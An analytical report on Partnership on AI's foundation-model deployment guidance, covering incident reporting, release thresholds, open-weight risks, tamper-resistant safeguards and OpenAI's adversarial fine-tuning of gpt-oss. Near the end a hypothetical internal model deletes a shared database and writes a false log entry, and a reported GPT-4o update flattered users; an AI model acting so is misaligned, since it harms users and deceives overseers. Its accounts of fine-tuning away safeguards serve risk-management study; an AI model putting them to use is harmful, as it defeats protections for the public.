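Once the model is in use, the provider should monitor it for problems, including risks from combining it with other models. Under the incident-reporting guideline, it should give outsiders a secure way to report safety incidents, let its own staff report them, and tell "appropriate regulators and partners" about critical ones "according to established criteria". PAI does not say who established the criteria, what makes an incident critical or how soon the provider should report it, which is consistent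 with its note that baseline practices were still emerging.

The gap matters because experts rate incident reporting very highly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, using PAI's guidance as one of their sources. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The survey's measure was broader than PAI's because it included near misses. Between 66% and 75% also backed protection for whistleblowers. PAI wants staff to be able to report incidents but doesn't mention protecting them from retaliation.

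These ratings are opinions, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, so a voluntary version would probably do less.

If monitoring turns up a serious problem, PAI says the provider can restrict the model to fewer uses or applications, suspend all use temporarily while it fixes the problem, or retire the model permanently. The baseline is for the provider to have a policy with its own criteria for choosing among these options.

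O'Brien and colleagues, who published about three weeks before PAI, offered a more specific set of measures. A company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, ban certain uses or shut the model down. PAI includes some of these as everyday safeguards, but its definition of "restrict" covers only the ban on certain uses. In the scenario with the AI agents, lowering the rate limit was the quickest way to reduce the harm, but it would not count as restricting the model under PAI's definition.

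They also wanted companies to settle in advance what should trigger a response, who has the authority to order it and what customers can switch to if the model becomes unavailable. Without such preparation, a company has strong reasons to hesitate, since it may lose revenue, break contracts and lose customers to a less careful competitor. PAI's request for criteria covers the triggers. It doesn't cover who can order a response or what customers can switch to, which a hospital that relied on a suspended model would want to know.

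The last post-deployment guideline, on transparency reporting, has an especially light baseline. To meet it, the provider joins efforts to set standards for reporting how people use models and break the rules. Publishing such reports is only recommended.

### Societal impact and the missing release threshold

Some of the societal guidelines are more specific than others. One baseline practice is to pay data workers above the local living wage, which an outsider could check against a figure. The provider should also assess the model's likely effects on human rights before release, drawing on the UN's principles for business, but publishing the results is only recommended. It should measure and report energy use and carbon emissions. For realistic synthetic media, it should offer labels that people can see or hear, as well as labels embedded in the file.

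The labour-market guideline applies only to frontier models offered through an API. It asks the provider to set "clear thresholds" for when labour-market risks are severe enough to disclose, and to consult experts and affected communities about those thresholds. It also asks the provider to assess the likely risks, share its findings and review the thresholds as technology changes. PAI leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, which might, for example, decide to publish a warning whenever it expects a model to eliminate more than 5% of the jobs in an occupation within two years.

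The word "threshold" appears nowhere else in the guidelines. PAI doesn't explain why it asked for thresholds here and not for cyberattacks or biological weapons. One possible reason is that every useful model affects somebody's job, so a provider needs some cut-off for what to disclose. Crossing the threshold leads only to disclosure. The provider can still release the model on schedule, and working with others to reduce the harm is a recommended practice.

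PAI treats the decision not to release a model as part of risk management. The provider sets up structures such as an independent safety board or an ethics review, and these define guidelines for release, "including when a model should not be released". PAI doesn't specify any ability, test result or level of risk that should count against release. If two companies each found that their model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, one could cancel the release and the other could go ahead, and both could meet the baseline if they had followed their own rules. PAI uses the same baseline wording for Advanced models.

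PAI had access to a somewhat stricter approach in Berkeley's risk-management profile. Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity was in PAI's working group, and the 2024 checklist refers providers to a draft of the profile for help with security. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) lists nine minimum practices from the profile. They include setting risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and applying the profile's steps when deciding whether to go ahead with each major stage of development or deployment. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, so it could set lax ones. But if it writes them down before testing, others in the company can at least see when it has ignored them.

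A stronger option is for a third party to set the limits. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the type of risk, thought that third-party limits that would immediately halt development or deployment would be effective. Support for incident reporting was stronger. A working group made up mostly of people from technology companies would probably have struggled to agree on such limits in 2023. Asking each provider to publish its own limits would have been an easier compromise, and PAI had already accepted the idea of self-set thresholds for jobs.

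## What does it ask when model weights are published?

Partnership on AI lists the same 19 guidelines for an Advanced model whether its weights are published or it is offered through an API. The baseline is also the same for 14 of them. In both cases, the provider should look for new risks, bring in outside evaluators, publish a key ingredient list and pay data workers above the living wage. The table shows the five guidelines whose baselines differ.

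| Guideline | Baseline behind an API | Baseline for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Test for fairness, harmful outputs and unintended uses | The same, plus a test of whether people could get round the safety features after release |
| Safeguards | Built-in safety features, terms of use with enforcement, identity checks, rate limits and content filters | A licence that bans harmful applications, and safety features that people cannot easily remove |
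| Monitoring | Ongoing monitoring procedures | Following user feedback, for example on GitHub and in forums |
| Decommissioning | Criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model | Criteria for ending hosting or changing the licence |
| Environment | Report the effects of development and deployment | Report the effects of development |

Most of these differences arise because the provider loses control of the model once its weights are published. This includes the environmental difference, since a provider can't measure the electricity that other people use to run its model. The open list still recommends checklists for "building responsibly on restricted models", so PAI seems to have written the API list first and then adapted it.

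### Rules that are hard to enforce

A company that sells API access can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. A licence for published weights may give the provider grounds to sue, but the provider first has to find out who broke it. That is realistic for some users. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and few companies are that large. A fraudster who downloads the same weights has much less to fear. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), points out that malicious users can simply ignore such restrictions.

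Publishing weights also makes monitoring harder. Behind an API, the provider can see the requests that customers send, although PAI asks only for "ongoing monitoring procedures" and doesn't mention usage logs. For published weights, PAI suggests reading what users write in public. This should turn up bugs and biased outputs, and it will turn up some misuse because people share altered models quite openly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that there are thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. But reading public posts won't reveal a person who runs a model at home to write phishing emails.

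Researchers are developing ways to trace an altered model back to its original, which could help providers enforce their licences. But Casper and colleagues say that mapping the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

A provider can restrict, suspend or retire a model behind an API if it causes problems. For published weights, PAI asks for a policy on when to stop hosting the model and when to change the licence to limit or prohibit further use. Neither step deletes copies that people have already downloaded, and a new licence, depending on its terms, may not bind those who downloaded the model under the old one.

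Some practices achieve less with open weights, though PAI words them the same way for open and restricted models. For example, it recommends that all providers of Advanced models publish aggregated data on usage and violations, but providers of open weights will mostly not have this data. PAI also asks for embedded labels in realistic synthetic media. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2023 that the watermarks then available for AI-generated text did not survive changes to the model, and Casper and colleagues described much the same weakness in 2026.

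PAI partly makes up for this with the extra test before release, because anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. The test is a baseline practice for Advanced models and a recommended practice for Specialized models. PAI lets the provider decide what result should delay or stop the release.

### Can anyone build safeguards that last?

The most demanding practice on the list for open releases is to build in safety features that "cannot be easily removed or bypassed post-release". PAI qualifies this with "if applicable" for Specialized models, but not for Advanced ones. Anyone who runs the model can switch off a filter that checks its answers, so the protection has to be in the weights themselves.

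Developers have mostly tried to add such protection after a model's main training, by teaching it to refuse or by suppressing what it knows about a dangerous subject. This has not worked well. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, as Casper and colleagues found in their review. (A step is one small update to the weights, usually based on several examples.)

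Keeping the dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. For a gentler version, they used a second program in the final phase to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

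The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data brought no clear improvement over filtering alone.

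How hard the safeguard is to remove depends on what the attacker lacks. Casper and colleagues estimate that the computing for an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training material is harder to get. *Deep Ignorance* relied on test questions and documents that had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. So filtering may stop an amateur with a rented computer, but it would probably only slow down a group with its own biologists.

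Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Another defence reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. This weakness matters more for today's models, which routinely search the web. Filtering also seems to do little about general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without specialised knowledge.

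*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to biological models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving such proteins but not at other tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is relevant to PAI's guidance because PAI classes scientific models as Advanced, and developers usually publish the weights of scientific models.

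In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data, then used some of it at regular intervals during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. They measured how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest. The method also caused some loss of knowledge in biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

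A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels. The figure isn't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models and different measures of recovery. Nobody has yet shown that either method works in a model as large as today's leading models.

PAI therefore set a minimum in 2023 that providers had no known way to meet, unless "easily" means very little. Three years later, providers can make safeguards considerably harder to remove for some kinds of scientific knowledge. The method that has worked best is taking dangerous material out of the training data, but PAI's list for open releases only tells providers to check that data for bias.

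### The advice for frontier models

PAI advises providers of frontier models with open weights to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have established confidence in their risk management. It adds that open release may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

PAI doesn't explain what would count as adequate, who would judge it or how long "initially" lasts. It also gives no further guidance to a provider that follows the advice, keeps its model behind an API for a year and then wants to publish the weights. Such a provider would presumably turn to the Advanced list. Because PAI sets no minimum period, even the twelve days between Moonshot's opening its API for Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights could count as a staged rollout.

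The main reason for the advice is that nobody can take a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, because it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

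Before release, a provider doesn't know everything its model can do. Waiting to publish a model that turns out to be harmless delays open access by some months, but the danger from publishing a harmful one lasts as long as people keep copies. When a provider knows little about a model, it makes sense to wait at first, because it can still publish later.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the waiting period reveals anything. Six months of API use might well show that a model is good at fraud. It is less likely to show what the model could do after retraining, because ordinary API customers can't retrain it. A provider could first let some customers fine-tune the model through its API, an intermediate step that Casper and colleagues mention and PAI does not. Waiting also achieves much less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

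### The objection from marginal risk

In December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues cited PAI's advice in their overview of policies that affect open models. They didn't criticise it directly, but the test they proposed for such policies challenges it. They wanted policymakers to consider marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists, whether closed models or older technologies such as search engines. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model or a library, keeping the weights private protects nobody and deprives the public of the benefits of openness. Open models allow research that needs access to the weights, they spread power beyond a few companies, and their developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed developers in a 2023 index of transparency.

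The Stanford authors went through the main threats and found little good evidence of marginal risk for most of them:

- **Disinformation:** Spreading false stories is harder than writing them, so the platforms that control what people see are a better place to intervene.
- **Biological weapons:** Studies that found dangerous information in models' answers had not acknowledged that Wikipedia and published scientific reports contained the same information. An attacker would also need a laboratory and the skill to use it.
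- **Cyberattacks:** Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses.
- **Phishing:** The text of the email is usually harmless, and the danger comes from the malicious software attached to it.
- **Voice-cloning scams:** It was unclear whether they worked better than ordinary scams, although a closed provider can at least trace a recording to a paying customer.

Sexual imagery was the exception. People had already used open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child abuse. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a companion blog post to the brief, refers to "vast amounts" of such material. Safeguards on closed models worked relatively well against it.

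This is awkward for PAI because image generators are one of its examples of Advanced models, for which it accepts open release. So PAI advised caution for frontier models, where the harm was mostly speculative, and allowed open release for the kind of model whose harm was best documented. A defender of PAI could correctly reply that a pandemic would be far worse than anything an image generator can do. But the Stanford paper also notes that image models take much less computing power to train than large language models. Any policy that reserves its strictest treatment for the largest models will therefore not apply that treatment to image generators.

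The brief's assessment of biological risk is more out of date. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce weapons. An equally capable open model would lack the controls that both companies place on these models, so its marginal risk would be greater than the evidence suggested in 2023.

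Three of the brief's ten authors, Bommasani, Klyman and Longpre, later helped write the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues, which expresses more concern than the brief. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds, and that some might enable serious misuse even with safeguards. But they still consider it unclear how much risk open models add, and caution that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

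### PAI's reply and the US consultation

In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments for a report, ordered by President Biden, on open-weight models. PAI accepted most of the objection in its *Response to the NTIA Request for Comment*. It agreed that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, and that the government should place special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence showed that the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. It also endorsed an open letter defending openness, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla.

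PAI said open release might add to risk because nobody can reverse it and providers struggle to monitor what happens afterwards. It thought these problems mattered most for frontier models, because dangerous capabilities can emerge in them unexpectedly. It repeated its advice to begin with restricted access.

PAI told the government not to restrict open models without evidence, and told developers to hold back their best models because there was no evidence yet. These positions are compatible, since evidence should come before both a government ban and a release that a developer can't undo.

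PAI's definition of a frontier model also supports its argument. A model well ahead of the state of the art has no closed equivalent, so nobody can show that the same help is already available elsewhere. But this reasoning applies only to models that qualify because of their capability. A weak model that counts as frontier because it can send emails may add very little risk, yet PAI's advice treats it the same way.

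In July 2024, the NTIA reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. This was close to what PAI had asked for. Others, including the organisers of the open letter, had asked for much the same, so the outcome is weak evidence of PAI's influence.

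### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A year later OpenAI had to judge the marginal risk of its own model, gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI studied what a determined attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). PAI asks providers to test whether safety features would survive a release. The OpenAI team assumed they would not, and measured how dangerous the model could then become. The team's question is more useful, given how easily others had removed safeguards from earlier models.

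The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, it made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It compared them with three open models from Chinese companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

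In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on average in four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the open models, when both could browse the web. It scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

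OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The most likely explanation for the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is that halving the data on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the subject altogether.

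Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their study. They did not give the other open models the same treatment, so those models may be more capable than the comparison suggests. This strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, although it took advice from outside groups including METR and SecureBio.

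They also identified a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. Suppose each new open model scores only 3 points higher on dangerous biology than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. The team therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Neither PAI's response to the NTIA nor the Stanford brief addressed this problem.

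### What other developers report

Few developers publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues chose the most downloaded open-weight model that each of ten organisations released between January and October 2025, and read the models' technical reports. The table shows how many of the reports mention each type of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
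| Testing what happens when someone alters the model | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 of 10 |

Only the gpt-oss report covered alteration tests. Some of the six mentions of training data were only a sentence or two long, and some concerned later safety training rather than the main training data, where filtering seems to matter most. Of the reports on image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, only those on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned selecting data for safety.

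Four of the ten models came from companies with staff in PAI's working group: Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four are general-purpose language models of the kind PAI classes as Advanced, so PAI's baseline for them included testing whether safeguards survive a release. Only OpenAI reported such a test. The survey ends before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and today's other leading open models, and Casper and colleagues stress that developers may do more than they report. But PAI's baseline also includes publishing the methods and results of pre-release tests, so a company that ran the test but didn't publish the results would still fall short.

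## What did the public comments change?

Partnership on AI (PAI) said the comments on the 2023 text showed the need to examine who is responsible for what across the value chain. PAI responded mainly with work on open models, where the original developer has the least control. It held a workshop in April 2024, published a report in July and issued three checklists in November.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the comments. PAI doesn't appear to have published them or said how many it received, and a web search turns up no individual submissions. PAI had already listed shared responsibility as future work when it launched the guidance, before anyone had commented, so the comments may only have made the subject a higher priority.

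Responses to another consultation are easier to trace, because PAI's checklist for open models links to those that GitHub, Meta, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley sent to the NTIA about open weights.

### The workshop with GitHub

PAI held the workshop with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 11 April 2024 and published the result, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, on 11 July.

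The acknowledgements name 23 participants, from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, research groups such as the Allen Institute for AI, and civil society groups including the ACLU and Thorn, which works on child safety. Anthony Barrett and Yolanda Lannquist had been in PAI's original working group. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman had helped write the Stanford brief on marginal risk. The list includes two people from GitHub but nobody from Hugging Face or Civitai, a site for sharing image models, although PAI's map lists both as examples of hosting services.

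GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* argued that policymakers often understand API access better than they understand open-source projects, where many separate groups contribute. GitHub had a direct interest in the outcome, since it hosts some 1.6 million repositories of open-source AI components.

### Who is in the value chain?

Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang mapped nine kinds of participant in their report. For a medical chatbot, for example, Nvidia makes the chips, and Common Crawl supplies text from the web. Meta trains Llama and publishes the weights, which Hugging Face hosts. Another team fine-tunes Llama on medical material to make Meditron. A developer builds an application on Meditron, an app store distributes it and a patient uses it. Evaluators may test the model or the application at several points.

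The order can vary, and one organisation can do several of these jobs. A hosting site that also runs models for its visitors can watch how people use them, much as an application developer can. With closed models, a single company may do almost everything. PAI thought this could make it easier to hold someone accountable, but it also concentrates control and makes the process harder for outsiders to see.

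PAI also separated misuse from reckless use. A fraudster who removes a model's safeguards is misusing it, while a start-up that puts an untested model into a medical app is being reckless. Better documentation may help the start-up but won't stop the fraudster. PAI suggested that governments addressing misuse may also need measures outside AI, such as security rules for biological laboratories.

### The fifteen strategies

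PAI sorted its 15 strategies by whether they prevent harm, detect it or respond to it. It named the organisations with the main responsibility for each strategy, and in some cases others that should support them.

| Group | Strategy | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data | Providers | Adapters |
| | Evaluate safety and misuse | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
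| | Label AI-generated content | Providers, application developers | None |
| | Give guidance and tools to later developers | Providers | Adapters |
| | Publish a licence that bans harmful uses | Providers | None |
| | Moderate hosted models | Hosting services | None |
| | Add safety measures for particular uses | Adapters, application developers | None |
| | Release in stages | Providers | None |
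| | Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers | Adapters |
| | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | None |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosting services |
| | Set up incident reporting | Providers, hosting services, application developers | Adapters |
| Respond | Penalise people who break the rules | Hosting services, application developers | None |
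| | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing models | Providers, hosting services | Adapters |
| | Report on usage and violations | Providers, hosting services, application developers | None |

Model providers still have a main responsibility for 12 of the 15. Application developers have six and hosting services five. Adapters have one, which they share with application developers, even though fine-tuning is how people remove a model's safeguards. PAI expected that adapters might need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matured.

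The assignments were also tentative. PAI called them an "initial workshop consensus", and its open questions included which organisations were best placed to carry out each strategy.

Hosting services gained the most specific new duties. PAI suggested that they provide a structured way to report harmful models, check whether each model's documentation is adequate, and decide in advance which licences they will enforce. They could also review documentation before accepting certain models, though PAI warned that this would be awkward for projects that change constantly and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. GitHub has an interest in that objection because it would have to do the reviewing, but the practical problem is real when developers upload a new version every few days.

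### One harm, followed along the chain

PAI illustrated the strategies with non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of people who haven't agreed to them. This was a good choice because the Stanford brief had found better evidence for this harm than for any other from open models.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image generator. Someone fine-tunes it to undress women in photographs and uploads the new version to a hosting site. A developer builds an app on the new version. A man uses the app on a photo of a colleague and posts the result on social media.

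The provider could have made this harder by screening the training data for sexual material. PAI's advice on images of child abuse is more detailed. It recommends that providers compare their data with databases of known images, remove and report any matches, and keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content so that a model is less likely to learn to combine them.

The provider and the adapter can both add filters that block such images. In this case the adapter is the culprit, so the provider's filter is the only one, and the adapter can remove it. The hosting site has more power, because it can take the model down, suspend the uploader's account or hide the model from search results. The app developer can detect such images and let users report them, assuming the app wasn't designed to make them. The social network can limit how far the picture spreads, though none of the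 15 strategies is assigned to social networks.

If the man had downloaded the original weights, fine-tuned them at home and sent the picture privately to a few friends, only the provider's choice of training data and its built-in safeguards could have hindered him. Partnership on AI accepts that what each organisation can do depends on the incident. The value-chain approach works best against harms that pass through a hosting site, an app or a social network. Much of this imagery does, because most people who want it can't fine-tune a model themselves.

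### Where PAI expected the strategies to fail

PAI acknowledged weaknesses in its own proposals. Typically, only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, and enforcement costs money. Licences that ban certain uses also conflict with the open-source norm of letting people use software for any purpose. PAI worried that strict terms could drive developers to models with looser ones, reducing use of the safest models and investment in them.

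PAI wrote that nobody could yet build a watermark into a language model's weights, and that no robust method existed for watermarking text from either open or closed models. The company that runs a closed model can add a watermark as the model generates text, but someone who runs an open model can skip that step. PAI saw more promise in watermarks for images, sound and video.

Providers can rarely monitor models that people run on their own computers, so PAI suggested that hosting services, which can see at least some of the use, consider publishing the usage reports for such models. It added that nobody knew how many people preferred to run models locally, which matters because if most users rent access from a hosting service for lack of hardware, the service can monitor most of the use. Penalties are similarly limited, since a site that relies on logins can punish a registered user who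 uploads a harmful model more easily than the people who download it.

### The November 2024 checklists

PAI turned three of the website's eleven lists into separate checklists. The checklist for frontier models behind an API repeats the website's list of 22 guidelines nearly word for word, apart from the looser test of what counts as frontier and the mention of agentic AI. The checklist for closed frontier models has a fuller entry on responsible iteration than the website does. PAI wrote that it meant the checklists to inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

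The checklist for Advanced models with open weights is a different document from the list it was based on. PAI replaced the 19 guidelines with the 15 strategies from July, almost unchanged. Some of what this added is valuable:

- Providers should filter harmful material out of training data, which the website's list doesn't ask for.
- Evaluators can fine-tune a model to make it behave as badly as possible. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss a year later.
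- PAI quotes a suggestion that developers hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones when they evaluate the risk of abuse, because they can do less after release.
- Organisations might adopt policies to protect whistleblowers.

But the checklist no longer includes the guidelines on data workers' pay, human rights and environmental impact, or those on security and the key ingredient list. It also no longer includes a step for providers to set up a process for deciding when not to release a model. These omissions probably happened because PAI reused its July report as a complete checklist, not because it decided that these subjects no longer mattered. That report was about preventing and handling harm from open models, so PAI had little reason to discuss wages or carbon emissions in it.

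The checklist's wording is also less demanding, because PAI dropped the distinction between baseline and recommended practices. For example, testing whether safety features would survive a release is part of the website's minimum, but in the checklist it is something a provider's evaluations "can include", so a provider that skips the test might still meet the checklist.

The original list is still on the website, and PAI doesn't say which version an open provider should follow. The safest course is to use both, because the website's list is better on the provider's own responsibilities and the checklist is better on everyone else's.

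### A narrower reason for caution

The July report and the open checklist also changed PAI's advice on releasing frontier models in stages. On the website, PAI advises starting with restricted access for any frontier model. In 2024 it tied this advice to only two of the four frontier tests, self-learning and the ability to act directly in the real world. In a footnote, PAI describes these as "capability thresholds in addition to compute".

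Naming particular abilities gives a provider a clearer reason to hold back than saying that a model is new or large. But read literally, the new wording leaves out a model that greatly exceeds its rivals in biology if it doesn't act or learn by itself. PAI probably didn't intend this, since the same passage still refers to unprecedented capabilities. PAI also doesn't say how much of either ability a model must have to qualify. Elsewhere in the report, it acknowledges that nobody had yet specified the risk thresholds that might count against an open release.

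PAI gave more detail about what the stages could be. A provider might start with a small group of trusted partners, then add more researchers and developers, and open the model to the public only if the evidence from each stage supports it. The provider could also publish the training data, the architecture or its safety tools while keeping the weights private. Outside researchers could then look for bias in the data, for example, without anyone being able to run the full model. PAI warned that weights might still leak during a restricted stage.

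### Has PAI kept the guidance up to date?

Partnership on AI expected to publish a revised version in spring 2024 but missed that date. On the day of the launch, Rebecca Finlay emailed partners that it would come "later in the year". Singer (2023), writing from Apple, forwarded her email to a public mailing list on web standards in *Introducing Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. PAI met this looser date if its report and three checklists count as an updated version.

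The website lists four further plans, and PAI's record on them is mixed:

- **Shared responsibility:** PAI promised to explore how to divide responsibility along the value chain, and did so in the July report.
- **Help with implementation:** PAI promised practical options for putting the main guidelines into operation. The checklists go some way towards this, and PAI also held a workshop on AI safety in practice with MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.
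- **Case examples:** PAI promised to bring together a group that would apply the guidance and report publicly through yearly examples or analysis. None appears on Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the project's list of publications, which in August 2026 still ended with a post from 26 November 2024.
- **Current categories:** In July 2026 Partnership on AI had still not updated its model and release types, whose examples include Bard. The latest update on the website dated from July 2024, so it did not mention even the November checklists.

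The missing case examples are probably the greater loss. Readers can easily ignore an outdated product name, but PAI could have learned which practices were too vague to follow from a few accounts of real companies using the guidance.

PAI has continued to work on AI safety, but much of its attention has moved to agents. Partnership on AI's *From Code to Consumer*, a blog post published with the July report, had already presented the value-chain map as a starting point for anticipating how agents would change the industry. In September 2025, PAI published three pieces on agents, covering failure detection, global governance and preparation for agent governance. As of April 2026, Partnership on AI's *AI Agents*, the page that collects this work, listed nothing newer.

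Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which bears directly on the guidance, argues that risk changes fundamentally when a system takes actions, because its failures can directly cause financial loss or disrupt critical processes. Elsewhere, Partnership on AI gives the example that a chatbot that makes a mistake may list the wrong restaurants, while an agent may book the wrong table.

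Yet the website's list of updates doesn't include any of the work on agents. A provider whose model counts as frontier because it can act gets a list of practices from 2023, with no pointer to PAI's later, more detailed writing on the problem.

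## What does it ask of models kept inside the company?

Partnership on AI lists eight guidelines for a frontier model in Closed Development, where only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use it, compared with 22 for one offered through an API.

PAI published one version of this list on the website and another as a checklist in November 2024. The table compares their baseline practices.

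| Guideline | Website | 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Novel risks | Run experiments and regular red teaming to find new dangers | Also study what could happen if people connect the model to unexpected systems |
| Responsible iteration | Start small, test and fix problems along the way | Also forecast capabilities, try a limited release first and adapt |
| Security | No security practices; the text describes the pre-systems card | Set security standards from the start and test for leaks and manipulation |
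| Risk management | Set up bodies and processes that define when not to release a model | The same |
| Internal evaluation | Test for fairness, harmful outputs, novel risks and unintended uses | The same |
| Red teaming | Use internal and external red teaming throughout development | Also choose independent experts with a reason to find flaws, and disclose findings |
| Labour sourcing | Pay data workers above the local living wage and give them clear instructions | The same |
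| Environment | Measure the effects of development | Also report them, and include deployment |

The misplaced text under security matters more here than it would elsewhere, because a stolen model is no longer closed. A provider needs both documents to get what PAI presumably intended. If it follows only the website, it will write down its plans before research begins but get no advice on preventing theft. The checklist includes the security advice but omits the pre-systems card and the safety case that PAI recommends alongside it.

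Partnership on AI probably made the closed-model checklist by cutting down the API list. That would explain why the checklist still describes its release type as restricted API access, why its stricter practices match those for API models, and why it advises trying a limited release before full deployment, which is odd for a model that may never leave the company. If so, Partnership on AI may not have meant to make the closed-model checklist stricter.

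Both versions also tell the provider to include what it learns from internal evaluations in its public reporting, "per guidance below", but no guidance on public reporting follows in either version. A provider could read this line as an instruction to publish its results or as a leftover that it can ignore.

### What PAI leaves out

The list for models kept inside the company omits all four post-deployment guidelines, which cover monitoring, incident reporting, decommissioning and transparency reporting. It also omits external evaluation, public reporting, documentation for other developers, and safeguards such as identity checks. It leaves out five of the seven societal guidelines, including those on human rights and severe labour-market risks.

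Some of these omissions are sensible, because a company with no outside customers has no outside developers who need documentation and no outside users to give feedback.

Monitoring and incident reporting are different, because they would be just as useful inside a company. Suppose a company lets its engineers use a new model from April and opens the API in September. In June an engineer asks the model to clear out some old test files, and it deletes a shared database and writes a false entry in the log. Under the API list, the company should have been monitoring for this and given staff a way to report it, and it should tell regulators if the incident is critical. The closed list has no such practices. PAI does want closed providers to have regular processes for finding new risks, and a careful company might choose to include monitoring in those.

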